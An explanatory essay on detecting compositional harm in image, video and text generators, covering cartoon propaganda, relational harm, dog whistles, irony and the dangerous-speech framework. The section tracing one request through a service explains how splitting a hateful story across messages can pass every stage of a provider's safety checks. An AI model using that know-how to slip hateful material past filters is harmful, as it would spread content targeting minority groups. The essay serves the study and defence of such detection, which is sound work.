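# Detecting harm that arises when an innocent style carries harmful content in generative models

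## What compositional harm is and how generated content is checked

Compositional harm comes from how the parts of a work combine, such as a style with a subject, a picture with its caption, or one scene with the next. Someone who judges each part alone will miss it. This has become a practical problem for generators, the AI models that produce images, video or text on request, because the companies that run them rely on automatic detectors to keep out hateful, violent or sexual material. A detector here is any system that judges whether content is harmful. Some are small classifiers that score a single picture, and others are large vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. A benign style is a look or tone that people associate with harmless content, such as that of a children's cartoon or a joke. Many detectors look for things that are harmful by themselves,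 such as a slur, a wound or a swastika, and a harmful work in a benign style may contain none of these.

Elvira Bauer's *Trust No Fox* (1936), a picture book for German children, shows how compositional harm works. Julius Streicher, who ran the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, published it. According to the German Propaganda Archive at Calvin University, the print run was around 100,000 copies and many schools used the book. One illustration shows the same lawyer's office twice. First a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer, and then the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) reproduce the pair in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* as a forerunner of what they test in image generators. In their reading, each picture alone is a fairly ordinary scene, and the contrast creates the slander that the lawyer grew rich by cheating his clients.

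Small details create the contrast. Green (2023), in *The Discursive Construction of Antisemitism in Nazi Children's Books*, lists them: the wall calendar changes from August 13 to June 21, the farmer's moneybag and his wife's basket are empty, and the lawyer has acquired a monocle and a thick cigar. A viewer has to recognise the same man in both pictures, notice that months have passed, and infer the cause.

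Parts of this example are harmful on their own, though. Green describes the lawyer in the first picture as having a hooked nose and thick lips, and a poem beside the pictures tells the whole story and ends by calling him a thief. A detector could catch the page from the poem or the caricature without comparing the pictures. Bauer had no filter to get past and so no reason to be subtle, but someone who does face a filter has good reason to drop the poem and the caricature and keep the contrast.

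### Three cases that look alike

Harm that looks innocent comes in at least three kinds, and a detector needs different knowledge for each.

Sometimes the style is benign but the content would be harmful in any style. Nazi propagandists drew Jewish people as rats and octopuses, and recent AI-made images on TikTok use apes to mock Black people. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnimalFarm* that such a scene stays hateful whether its subject is a human or a cartoon animal, as long as a viewer can still recognise the stereotype. This suggests checking an image by imagining the same scene as a photograph of people. If it is still hateful, the harm comes from the content rather than the style. A detector therefore has to recognise the same setting, clothes, props and treatment when the human face is gone. The choice of animal can still add to the harm, because drawing people as rats adds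 an insult that drawing them as rabbits would not.

In other works, every part is harmless, and the harm comes from the relation between them. Bauer's two offices would be an example without the caricature and the poem. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a milder one in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*: a syringe is a medical tool and white powder could be flour, but a picture with both suggests drug use. The instructions for generating test topics in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) list many kinds of relation that can create such harm: spatial relations, the roles or identities of the people, combinations of symbols, implied sequence or cause, and pieces of evidence that become meaningful only when a viewer has all of them.

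There is decent evidence that ordinary viewers perceive this harm and that it is absent from the parts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, recruited 20 people to judge 144 short videos. One group watched each video whole, and a separate group watched only its components, in shuffled order. For videos whose harm was supposed to arise from the sequence of scenes, the first group judged them harmful 96.25% of the time and the second group 2.5%. Harmless videos on related themes stayed near 3% in both groups, so the viewers were not simply reacting to a sensitive subject. Most of the videos were synthetic, but the gap was about as wide for real ones from social media (93.75% against 6.25%).

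Leng and colleagues point out that running an ordinary detector on each part and combining the verdicts cannot work. If every panel of a hateful story is harmless on its own, a detector that judges each panel correctly gives the same verdicts as it would for a harmless story, so no rule for combining them can separate the two. The detector needs to process all the parts together, in order, and track which character is which. It also needs enough background knowledge to infer what the combination implies. For a picture with words on it, *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) makes this inference explicit by having the model describe the image and the text, work out what the text implies in that visual setting, and then give a verdict.

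Finally, coded signs, usually called dog whistles, look harmless to anyone who doesn't know their hostile meaning. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but on a bus or a football shirt it is just a number. A detector can't distinguish these uses from the sign alone. It needs information about the code and who uses it, and usually some context about who is speaking to whom. This information becomes outdated, since a new meme can give a hostile meaning to something that had none last year. Ambiguity also gives senders plausible deniability, which Zhang and colleagues list among the things that people who spread such material want.

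These cases overlap in practice. Some of the combinations Zhang and colleagues collected link an ethnic group to a particular food, and only a viewer who knows the stereotype would recognize the insult. A detector that is excellent at identifying relations could still miss it.

### A formal definition

Zhang and colleagues give the harmful relation a precise form, which they call Multi-Concept Compositional Unsafety. For two concepts it reads:

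F(v₁) = 1 and F(v₂) = 1 and F(G(v₁ ⊕ v₂)) = 0

Here v₁ and v₂ are visual concepts, such as a syringe and white powder. G is the whole generation system, which takes a request and returns an image. F is a safety judge that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. ⊕ stands for however the generator combines the concepts in one scene. The formula means that each concept is safe alone, but the image that combines them is unsafe. The general version allows any number of concepts, all of them safe alone.

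Zhang and colleagues also require the image itself to be unsafe and to show every concept in the request. If the generator draws the syringe but omits the powder, the harmless result is not evidence that the model is safe. A gory image with neither concept is unsafe for some other reason. Without this condition, a generator that often fails to draw the requested concepts would look safe. They therefore report the overall rate at which a model avoids these images, along with a second rate that covers only the images in which all the concepts appear.

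Much depends on F, an ideal judge that agrees with platform policies and human judgment. No such judge exists, so annotators and a trained classifier stand in for it, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, one of the study's 51 concept pairs, a meteor with the Earth, is filed under societal harm and public crisis, though it could also appear in an astronomy book.

The definition covers the harmful relation but not harmful content in a benign style. If a scene is hateful regardless of style, F returns 0 for the scene alone, so the case fails the first half of the definition. The definition also excludes most coded signs, because an ideal judge would know the code and call the sign unsafe by itself. A score on a test built to this definition is therefore weak evidence about cartoon propaganda or dog whistles.

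Wang and colleagues define something close to this for video, starting from the finished work instead of a list of concepts. They divide the video along some axis, such as time, or sound versus picture. The harm is distributed if every piece is harmless but some recombination of two or more pieces is harmful. Under this definition, the answer depends on where one cuts. If we cut Bauer's illustration between the two offices, each piece is harmless (caricature aside), but if we treat it as one picture, a single piece contains the harm. Engineers make the same choice, often without realizing it, whenever they decide how much of a conversation to give a detector at a time.

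### One request through a typical service

Suppose a user wants a new version of the lawyer pictures in a cheerful comic style, without the poem or the caricature, and asks for one picture per message. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a typical order of checks, and Zhang and colleagues' paper gives a similar general model of such services.

The chat model reads each message first and can decline to call the image generator. The opening message describes a couple in a lawyer's office, which gives it no reason to decline. By the second message, both descriptions are in the conversation, so the chat model has all the information it needs in principle, but it may not connect them. It also cannot see the picture that the generator will draw or any caption that the user may add afterwards.

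The prompt filter runs next, after the chat model has called the generator, and blocks the request if a classifier flags it. It is good at catching slurs and open requests for forbidden content. A simple filter receives only the current request and any picture the user has uploaded. An impoverished couple facing a rich lawyer is a sad scene, but there is little reason to call it hateful without the first picture. Newer services combine some inputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for example, describes a joint analysis of uploaded images and prompts.

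The generator then draws the picture. Developers can train it to avoid unsafe images, but they also train it to follow instructions faithfully, and Zhang and colleagues argue that instruction-following often outweighs safety training when the danger lies only in how elements relate to each other. Recent generators can also keep a character consistent from one picture to the next, which is useful for comics but here makes the lawyer recognisable in the second picture.

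The output check examines the finished image before the user receives it. It may be a set of classifiers, a vision-language model that reasons about the written policy, or both. This is the first stage with access to what the generator drew, so it can catch a caricature that nobody asked for. Two of the three cases are still hard for it. It may miss the cartoon animal if it was trained to recognize hate mainly from pictures of humans. If it receives one image at a time, it has only the fat man at a desk with two thin visitors, without the first office. Some services also give the checker the prompt, which may help with the syringe and the powder because both are in the same request and the same picture, but the prompt does not supply the first office.

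Every stage can therefore work correctly while the system still produces harmful content in an innocent style. Leng and colleagues tested five generators, and at most 6.2% of attempts at such stories were missing one or more panels.

Once the user posts the pictures, the platform takes over from the provider in checking them. Leng and colleagues distinguish the provider, which has the session history and can intervene before the next picture is generated, from the platform, which receives the finished set without the prompts. But the platform has information the provider lacked, such as the caption, the account that posted the pictures and the replies. For coded signs, that information may matter more than the prompt.

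Making every stage stricter can also lead a provider to refuse more legitimate requests. When OpenAI added chat refusals to its prompt and output blocking, the score for avoiding unsafe output on outside testers' prompts rose from 0.955 to 0.971, while the score for not refusing legitimate requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856.

### Measuring a detector

Take 100 images, of which 20 are harmful, and a detector that flags 16 of them.

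| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 4 | 76 | 80 |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the detector flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags (4 of 80, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful (12 of 16, or 75%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here that is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so poor recall lowers F1 even when precision is excellent. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 for harmless images (about 0.93 here), which gives 0.80. Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. This detector is right for 88 of the 100 images, but one that flagged nothing would be right for 80.

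Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of images in the test. The same detector, with 60% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, has a precision of about 99% when there are ten harmful images for every harmless one. Zhang and colleagues use roughly that mix in their test of safety filters, and they warn that it inflates precision. A public service may handle something closer to one harmful image in a thousand. At that rate, out of 100,000 images, the detector catches 60 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 4,995 harmless ones, so its precision is about 1%. Recall and the false-positive rate do not shift with the mix in this way, so they are safer to compare across studies.

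Even the false-positive rate depends on which harmless images are in the test. Holiday photographs are easy for a detector to classify as harmless, but a benign counterpart is much harder because it matches a harmful example in everything except what makes it harmful. Leng and colleagues wrote one for each of their hateful stories, with the same kind of setting and number of panels but an ordinary ending. For Bauer's illustration, the counterpart might show the couple coming back months later, still prosperous, to thank the lawyer. A detector that flags both versions has learned to flag pictures of Jewish lawyers whether or not they are hateful.

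## How dog whistles and irony hide a hostile meaning

A benign counterpart is easy to write for Bauer's lawyer story but much harder for the number 88, because the number's hostile and innocent uses can look exactly alike. Similarly, one person may post a racist cartoon to mock racists while another posts the same cartoon in earnest. Philosophers and linguists who study how speakers hide a meaning in this way, mostly in political speech, disagree about where the hidden meaning comes from. Some say it comes from the expression itself, some from what the expression reveals about the speaker, and others from what the audience already believes. A detector would need different information under each account.

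### Overt and covert dog whistles

The political use of the term "dog whistle" grew out of opinion polling. In 1988 Richard Morin of the *Washington Post* described how small changes to a survey question could produce very different answers, because respondents heard something in the question that the researchers did not. Later writers applied the term mainly to deliberate manipulation by politicians. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, distinguishes overt dog whistles, which the target audience is supposed to notice, from covert ones, which work only if the audience doesn't notice them. Either kind can be intentional or unintentional.

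An overt dog whistle is an utterance that the speaker designs to have two plausible interpretations, one of which is a private message for part of the audience. The rest of the audience doesn't know that the message exists. A dog whistle need not be hostile. Saul's mildest example is a Bugs Bunny cartoon with a reference to *Last Tango in Paris* that amuses parents but that their children don't notice. Saul's *Dogwhistles and figleaves* gives the number 88 as an example of a disguised Nazi message, and it works the same way.

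A mild political dog whistle appeared in George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union speech, when he spoke of "wonder-working power, in the goodness and idealism and faith of the American people". Most listeners heard routine patriotic rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians recognized a phrase from a hymn, in which the power belongs to Christ. Saul thinks they could have taken it to mean either that the power of Christ is in the American people or that Bush talks as they do and is one of them. When she presented the example in the United States, some Christians found the first interpretation exactly right, while others said it would make the sentence heretical.

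The best-known example of a covert dog whistle is the 1988 Willie Horton ad for George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign. It showed a photograph of Horton, a Black prisoner who had attacked a couple in their home while on furlough, but never mentioned race. On Saul's account, such an ad makes viewers' existing racial attitudes influence their vote without their noticing, and it stops working when somebody points this out. Because the ad has no hidden message to decode, she defines this kind of dog whistle by its intended effect. She compares it to deception, which also fails once the audience recognizes the intention. If she is right, asking viewers what the ad means could fail to reveal that it influenced them.

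People can also spread a dog whistle without knowing it. The Horton ad at first ran briefly in a small area, and most Americans saw it because news programs replayed it in stories about crime or negative campaigning. Saul calls these replays "amplifier dogwhistles". She does not hold the reporters responsible for the original message, though she thinks people who repeat such material should pay attention to its effects. A detector that judged only intent would flag the campaign's ad but pass the news replays, even though the footage is the same.

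### What a phrase reveals about the speaker

Henderson and McCready (2020), in *Towards functional, agent-based models of dogwhistle communication*, develop Saul's second reading of the hymn, in which the phrase shows what sort of person is talking. They call this a persona, meaning a bundle of social traits such as being against corporations and against vaccines. Listeners begin with a guess about the speaker's persona and revise it according to how often they expect each kind of person to use the phrase. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

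P(persona | phrase) = P(phrase | persona) × P(persona) / P(phrase)

Henderson and McCready use the example of Jill Stein, a candidate in the 2016 US presidential election, who said in an online question session that it was problematic for agencies tied to "big pharma" to test vaccines. Most people hear this as ordinary criticism of corporations, but anyone who knows anti-vaccine forums will recognize their vocabulary. Henderson and McCready assume that every listener starts with a 40% probability that Stein has a persona opposed to both corporations and vaccines. After hearing the phrase, listeners who know the vocabulary raise this to 60%, while others raise it only to 42%. The inputs are invented, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about real listeners or about Stein, who had also said that vaccines work.

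From these figures, a listener who knows the vocabulary would judge the phrase 2.25 times as likely to come from a speaker with that persona as from anyone else, while a naive outsider would judge it only about 1.09 times as likely. In this model, a dog whistle is an expression for which the two groups have very different ratios.

The model also shows when using one pays. For a single listener, the speaker's payoff is

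U = p × (1 + v_L + v_S)

where p is the probability that the listener assigns to the persona, v_L is how much the listener likes it, and v_S is how much the speaker does. The speaker adds this up over the whole audience. Suppose that insiders value the persona at +2, outsiders value it at −3, and the speaker is indifferent. With one insider and two naive outsiders, the total is 1.80 − 1.68 = 0.12, so the phrase is just worth using. If the outsiders learn the code, they too assign 60%, and the total drops to 1.80 − 2.40 = −0.60.

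Public exposure therefore gives users a reason to switch to a new code. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealized life cycle shaped by this kind of trade-off between what users gain from a code and how easily they can deny its hostile meaning. A list of known codes tends to include many that users are already abandoning, although 88 is still used despite long exposure.

### Code words that are not code

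In *Code words in political discourse*, Khoo (2017) argues that expressions such as "inner city" have no hidden meaning. He compares them with "funny", which can mean "humorous" or "strange", so "Smith is a funny man who is not humorous" makes sense. If "inner city" could also mean "poor and Black", it should make sense to speak of an inner city pastor who comes from, works in and lives in the suburbs, but that sounds like a contradiction.

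The philosopher Jason Stanley has a subtler proposal, that the racial content is conveyed in the background, the way "John stopped smoking" conveys that he used to smoke. Khoo replies that speakers can't deny background content of this sort without contradicting themselves, as someone would by saying "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all." But there is no contradiction in saying "Food stamp programs help many inner city families, most of whom are white."

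He explains the racial effect as an ordinary inference:

- Statement: x is C.
- Existing belief: if something is C, it is R.
- Inference: x is R.

In a harmless example from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone says that John went outside without an umbrella. The audience believes that anyone who does so in the rain gets wet, so they conclude that John got wet, though the speaker never said so. In the same way, when a politician says that a program will help inner city families, hearers who believe that those families are mostly poor and Black conclude that it will help poor Black people. They draw this conclusion even if the politician does not know that anyone holds this belief.

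If beliefs about places explain the effect of "inner city", then "densely populated, high-crime urban areas" should have the same effect, and it may well not. Khoo answers that people can believe something under one description and not under another, like a man who thinks the same London road runs north-south when he arrives by train and east-west when he walks. This is psychologically plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory is then compatible with the two phrases having the same effect or different ones.

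Khoo also concedes that the evidence doesn't settle whether hearers infer anything or merely associate the phrase with race. If hearers merely associate, a politician who quotes "inner city" to criticize it should stir up the same attitudes as one who uses it, which shouldn't happen if they infer. The answer matters to platforms because people who expose a dog whistle usually have to repeat it.

I find his argument convincing for "inner city" but much less so for 88, because neo-Nazis use 88 as a straightforward code for a particular slogan. So the theories are partly about different things.

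The accounts can still be compared on Bush's phrase. Khoo discusses the phrase and says that hearers who recognize it may conclude that the speaker is a Christian. The table applies each account to three changes in the speech.

| Change | Saul | Henderson and McCready | Khoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speechwriter had never heard the hymn | An unintentional dog whistle, with the same effect on believers | Believers revise their estimate just as much | Believers draw the same inference |
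| "Miraculous power" replaces the phrase | The hidden message is lost | The signal is lost, unless believers also favor the new phrase | The inference is lost, because it rested on a belief about the words; where the belief is about the subject, a synonym may work |
| Everyone already knows that Bush is one of them | A message about Christ's power still gets through | Almost nothing is left to signal | Nothing new to infer about the speaker |

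The accounts agree on the first change, which is that the effect on the audience doesn't depend on the speaker's intention. They disagree about the other two, and this affects what information a detector needs.

If the meaning is a code, the detector needs a dictionary that somebody keeps up to date.

If the meaning is a persona, the detector also needs to know about the speaker and the community. Suppose that neo-Nazis put 88 in their usernames 50 times as often as other people do. On a football forum where one account in a thousand belongs to a neo-Nazi, an account with 88 in its username has about a 5% chance of belonging to one. On a forum where one account in five belongs to a neo-Nazi, the chance is about 93%. These figures are invented, but they show why a single rule for 88 will fail on one of the two forums.

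On Khoo's account, the detector needs to know what the likely audience believes, including its prejudices. Of the three accounts, only this one explains Bauer's two offices without the poem and the caricature. An antisemitic reader combines what the pictures show with the belief that Jewish lawyers cheat, and infers the slander. The page contains no coded sign that a dictionary could list.

### Saying something and disowning it

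In 1926 a Michigan newspaper reported that bank robbers in Detroit had picked up a cashier on the street and asked him about his children. They told him he had a nice little family and asked whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to break it up. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* uses the case to explain insinuation, in which a speaker communicates a risky message Q (we will hurt them) through a sentence with an innocuous message L (you have a nice family). If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have been "just saying" L. Unlike a dog whistle, insinuation doesn't require an audience that misses the hidden meaning. The robbers can deny the threat even though the cashier understands it and they know he does.

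Such denials work even when everybody knows better. Camp argues that this is partly because the hearer had to supply Q and so bears some responsibility for it, and partly because nobody can directly check what a speaker privately meant. According to a 2026 MIT News article on Sam Berstler's work, people may also let a denial stand because challenging it would start an open conflict. On that view, a denial can succeed without being plausible. A platform that relies on user reports may therefore receive no reports from people who understood a veiled threat.

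Jokes offer more protection, because the speaker can disown L too. Camp describes a 1973 exchange in which President Nixon asked the reporter Helen Thomas whether she was still wearing slacks, had her turn around, and asked whether they cost less than gowns. She said no. "Then change", he replied, and the room roared with laughter. The remark was a joke, but Camp argues that Nixon also meant it. If Thomas had objected, she would have looked like a woman who couldn't take a joke. A funny format can therefore hide a message from a filter and also make it harder for the person it targets to object.

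Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that deniability also helps manipulative speech spread and seem acceptable. Her examples include dog whistles, generic stereotypes and racial figleaves, which are remarks such as "I'm not a racist, but" that give cover to a racist one. The argument is philosophical, and audience studies would be needed to show how large the effect is.

Deniability has limits. *Sounds of Silence or Are We Responsible for What We Avoid Saying* (Blog of the APA, 2017) points out that insinuation would be a "get out of jail free" card if even the remotest alternative interpretation excused a speaker. Camp would hold speakers to an unstated message when every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it.

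The setting of a remark can also be evidence against the excuse that it was a joke. In July 2016 Donald Trump said he hoped Russia would find Hillary Clinton's missing emails, and in 2019 he said he had been joking in front of 25,000 laughing people. Camp points out that he made the remark at a small press conference where nobody laughed. People can check that setting without knowing what he intended. Similarly, a detector can often use the caption, the replies and the place of posting, even though it cannot observe the poster's state of mind.

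### Irony, parody and Poe's law

Insinuation uses harmless words, but an ironist can say something openly hateful and claim not to mean it. Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, explain irony as an echo, in which the speaker repeats a thought that somebody else holds, or that people commonly hold, and shows contempt for it. For example, saying "Lovely sunshine" in a downpour mocks a forecast of sun.

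Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed a rival explanation in 1984, that irony is pretence. The speaker pretends to be someone foolish enough to say "Lovely sunshine" in earnest and expects the real audience to recognise the pretence. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some theorists think the two accounts can't be told apart and that others have combined them. Sperber (1984), in *Verbal Irony*, replied to Clark and Gerrig that pretence might describe parody but doesn't explain many types of irony proper. His concession about parody is significant here because mock propaganda posters and memes in the voice of an extremist are parodies.

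A cartoon might repeat the nineteenth-century slur that Irish immigrants are drunkards. On the echo account, a detector has to work out whose opinion the cartoon repeats and whether it treats that opinion with contempt. On the pretence account, it has to judge whether the intended audience can tell the cartoonist from the character. A detector can't answer either question from the slur alone. It often helps to ask who looks ridiculous at the end. If the bigot does, the irony is probably genuine, but if only the Irish do, calling the cartoon ironic does little to change what it communicates.

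Even this check sometimes fails, because sincere extremism and parody can be indistinguishable without a clear signal of intent. This observation is known as Poe's law, after Nathan Poe, who wrote in a 2005 internet discussion of creationism that without a winking smiley or other obvious sign of humor, any parody of a creationist will fool someone. His claim is weaker than the popular version, since a parody that fools someone may not fool everyone. It was also a quip on a forum, so moderators can't use it to estimate how often people are fooled. Adding a signal of humor only partly solves the problem, because a sincere extremist can easily add a winking smiley too.

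A leaked style guide shows that at least one extremist publication planned to exploit this confusion. The guide, which HuffPost published in December 2017, was for the *Daily Stormer*, a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin. It told contributors that unconverted readers should be unable to tell whether the site was joking. It also told them that the joking was a ploy and the hatred was real.

The *Daily Stormer*'s writers reversed the pretense in Clark and Gerrig's account, where an ironic speaker pretends to be a bigot and expects the audience to see through it. The writers were bigots who pretended to be joking. As with an overt dog whistle, insiders knew they were serious, while outsiders could not be sure. The guide is strong evidence of what one site intended, but it does not show that the method persuaded anyone, or that most people who share offensive jokes are doing the same thing.

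### Intent and the foreseeable reading

All this seems to count against automatic detection. If satire and propaganda differ only in what the author intended, nobody can tell them apart from the picture alone. A detector built to separate them will block satirists and miss any bigot who is careful enough.

The usual reply is that a policy can be based on how people will foreseeably understand a work, whatever its author meant. Camp finds this standard in both ordinary conversation and law. She argues that liability depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to interpret the words in that context, and that the speaker's own account of their intentions doesn't decide it.

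Khoo recommends something similar in political argument. When Congressman Paul Ryan spoke in 2014 about a culture of not working in "our inner cities", Congresswoman Barbara Lee said these were code words for what he really meant, "black". Ryan answered that his comment had nothing to do with race. Lee had accused him of a hidden intention, which was easy for him to deny. Khoo suggests she could have said instead that, given the stereotype, almost everyone would take the remark to be about poor Black neighborhoods, whether Ryan intended it or not.

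I think the reply succeeds against the objection as stated. According to the accounts of dog whistles, a hostile meaning can reach its audience without any hostile intent, so intent can't be the only thing worth judging. The standard also suits generated pictures, which a provider has to assess before anyone has posted them. But "foreseeable reading" can mean a strict test or a loose one. Camp's strict test holds speakers responsible for an unstated message only if no reasonable interpretation excuses them. A detector built on it would rarely flag innocent remarks but would miss most skillful insinuation. Khoo's looser test requires only that many hearers will draw the conclusion. He offers it as a way to criticize a remark, and if it were used as a rule for removing content, it would remove much ordinary discussion of urban poverty.

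A policy also has to specify whose reading counts. Overt dog whistles are designed so that a reasonable member of the public will miss them, so a test based on that person's reading would miss nearly all of them too. A better standard is a reader who knows the code and considers the context. That reader would treat 88 as a code in a white-power forum but not on a bus. Even this reader will be unable to decide some cases, such as whether a username ending in 88 belongs to a neo-Nazi or to somebody born in 1988 when the account offers no other clue.

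Intent still matters when a company decides whether to punish a user. A company can decline to produce a picture because of how people are likely to understand it, without accusing anyone. But banning someone for spreading hate is a judgment about that person, and a company that bans users based only on how people are likely to understand their pictures will sometimes punish those who, like Saul's reporters, didn't intend the hateful meaning.

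Covert dog whistles are the hardest case for this approach. If Saul is right, they work on people who are unaware of any second meaning, so there is no hostile reading to foresee. A policy would have to be based on the foreseeable effect instead, which requires evidence about how audiences respond.

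## What coded words, jokes and cartoons do to an audience

Experiments give decent evidence that hostile messages seem less hostile when they are joking or indirect. There is weaker evidence that this form changes what people do afterwards, and it covers small choices made within minutes, such as how much to donate. None of the experiments measured violence, which would be unethical to provoke in a laboratory. People who want to predict violence mostly study what leaders and newspapers said before it happened.

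### Dangerous speech

In the early 2000s Susan Benesch noticed that political leaders in many countries had used strikingly similar rhetoric in the months and years before major violence. She later founded the Dangerous Speech Project, whose guide defines dangerous speech as any expression, including pictures, that can make its audience more likely to condone violence against another group or take part in it. The definition includes condoning violence because even in large-scale violence only a small proportion of people carry out the attacks, while many more approve of them.

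The definition refers to risk because it is rarely possible to show that a message caused an attack. In The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), the project describes the definition as a prediction about the effect of speech, so it doesn't depend on whether the speaker feels hatred. A false rumor that another group is planning an attack can make violence look like self-defense, even if the rumor expresses no hatred and the people who share it are sincerely afraid.

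To make the prediction, an analyst considers five elements:

- **Message:** whether the content is inflammatory, openly or in code.
- **Audience:** whether the people who receive it are already fearful or otherwise easy to persuade.
- **Context:** whether there is a history of violence between the groups, competition over land or water, or a law that treats one group as inferior.
- **Speaker:** how much influence the source has over this audience.
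- **Medium:** how far the message travels, how often people hear it, and whether they have other sources of news.

Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary for speech to be dangerous. A leaflet can be dangerous, for example, even if nobody knows who wrote it.

The project also lists five hallmarks that recur in such messages. One is dehumanization, as when Hutu extremist media in Rwanda called Tutsi people cockroaches before the 1994 genocide. Another is "accusation in a mirror", or accusing the other group of planning the violence that one's own side intends. The remaining three are claims that the other group threatens the purity of one's own, that its men attack women and girls, and that moderates are traitors. Every example the project has collected contains at least one hallmark, but a hallmark alone doesn't make a message dangerous.

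Benesch started from cases where violence followed, so her collection shows that the hallmarks are common before atrocities, but not how often people use them without violence following. A detector based on these hallmarks would therefore have high recall on the collected cases, but an unknown false-positive rate.

One of the project's cases shows how an edit can turn harmless material into dangerous speech. A Pakistani charity's video to raise awareness of child abduction showed a mock kidnapping that ended with the child's safe return. In 2017, a version without the ending or the charity's name spread on WhatsApp in India, with a false claim that it showed real kidnappers there. The clip inspired lynchings. Mobs killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018 as many such rumors circulated. The project calls someone who redistributes or distorts a message a "second speaker". The charity's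 original would pass any reasonable safety check, and the shortened clip might too if a detector saw it without the false claim.

### One cartoon, two speakers

In 1914, when 376 people from India tried to immigrate to Canada on the ship *Komagata Maru*, the *Vancouver Sun* printed a cartoon called "Will the Dyke Hold?" It showed a tidal wave in the shape of a man in a turban, racing toward the Canadian coast. Suppose a history teacher and the leader of an anti-immigrant vigilante group each ask an image generator to redraw the cartoon in a picture-book style. Both get the same image and post it.

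| Element | Teacher | Vigilante leader | What the generator can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A flood metaphor, as an example of old propaganda | The same metaphor, as a warning | The request and the picture, but not a later caption |
| Audience | A class that is studying immigration | Followers who already fear immigrants | Only what the user mentions |
| Context | No recent violence | An attack on a migrant hostel last week | History and perhaps the news, but not where the picture will go |
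| Speaker | Little influence outside the class | A leader whom the followers trust | Past requests and claims it can't verify |
| Medium | One slide in a lesson | A group chat whose members forward everything | The language of any words in the picture, but not the channel |

The teacher's post is very unlikely to encourage violence, while the leader's plausibly could. The difference comes almost entirely from the four elements on which the generator has the least information. It has good information about the message but can only infer the audience, and both elements are always necessary.

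More than one Kenyan told Benesch that they heard messages in English or Kiswahili with their heads and messages in their mother tongue with their hearts. The language of a message is available to the generator, but it is weak evidence of danger, because people also write harmless messages, such as birthday cards, in their mother tongue.

The project's analysts assess a message by trying to predict its effect on the people most likely to commit violence. A provider that assumed such an audience for every request would refuse the teacher too. If it relied on what users said about themselves, the leader could claim to be a teacher. A more workable approach is to refuse when the request itself supplies the missing elements, for instance by naming a town where an attack has just happened and asking for something to stir up the residents. The platform where the picture appears can better judge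 the rest.

The project opposes censoring dangerous speech. It prefers to teach people to recognize such speech and respond to it, and it uses the framework partly as an early warning system. A company that uses the five elements to block pictures goes beyond what the framework's designers recommend. Speech tends to be coded for months or years before violence and to become explicit only just before it, so a detector that catches only explicit calls to violence will usually give little warning.

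### How a joke changes what people see

In *Subtle Cues, Major Shifts*, Schmid, Greipl and Rieger (2026) tested indirect hostility by changing the caption on the same picture. They showed 141 people in Germany, mostly students, a mock social media feed with one post about migrants. Depending on the group, the caption called the migrants scum, warned "We are flooded!!", implied in a joke that they were convicts, or neutrally mentioned the situation at the border. Half of each group saw a second picture with similar captions, and the choice of picture made no significant difference. Participants rated the post from 1 to 5.

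| Caption | Socially acceptable | Hostile | Likely to incite violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 1.47 | 4.50 | 4.37 |
| Fear | 2.17 | 3.84 | 4.47 |
| Joke | 2.11 | 3.16 | 3.31 |
| Neutral | 3.08 | 2.49 | 3.15 |

The caption made a large difference, accounting for 38% of the variation in hostility ratings, 28% for incitement and 21% for acceptability. The joke lowered perceived incitement to about the level of the neutral caption, even though its average humor rating was only 1.47 out of 5. So a joke may make a post seem milder even when people don't find it funny.

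Participants found the fear caption more acceptable than open abuse but just as likely to incite violence. This fits Benesch's view that fear can be as dangerous as hatred, though the ratings are students' guesses about how other people might react. A policy that ranks posts by how hostile they sound would probably underrate the danger of this caption.

In an earlier study, *Humorous hate speech on social media*, Schmid (2023) asked 41 people to think aloud while they looked at hateful memes. Their reactions suggest that a familiar format can hide hostility. One 18-year-old called a meme "Very cool!" and then added that he had seen only the picture and had not yet read the text. Others laughed when they recognized a popular template and frowned a moment later. A few people liked memes they didn't understand, sometimes because the cartoonish look made them think the memes must be funny. The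 speaker also mattered to one French woman, who said that a meme about terrorists in France would be worse from a German neighbor than from her French cousin.

Schmid then asked 65 students to classify 48 memes about women as hostile or not. They called 67.3% of the humorous hate memes hostile, compared with 84.1% of the hate memes without humor. Humor therefore roughly doubled the share of hate memes that they did not call hostile, from about 16% to 33%. Schmid had expected the students to take longer to judge the humorous ones because they would have to look past the joke first, but the difference was only about a third of a second and was not statistically significant.

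People who believed that jokes are just jokes were less likely to call the memes hostile, but they were equally lenient toward the memes without humor, so their leniency seems to extend to sexist content generally. A larger project, the University of Mannheim's *Online Hate Speech*, found a similar pattern in how people want platforms to respond. More than 2,500 people in Germany and the United States rejected overt hate much more strongly than subtle forms such as discriminatory language. A platform that relies on users to report hateful jokes will probably receive too few reports.

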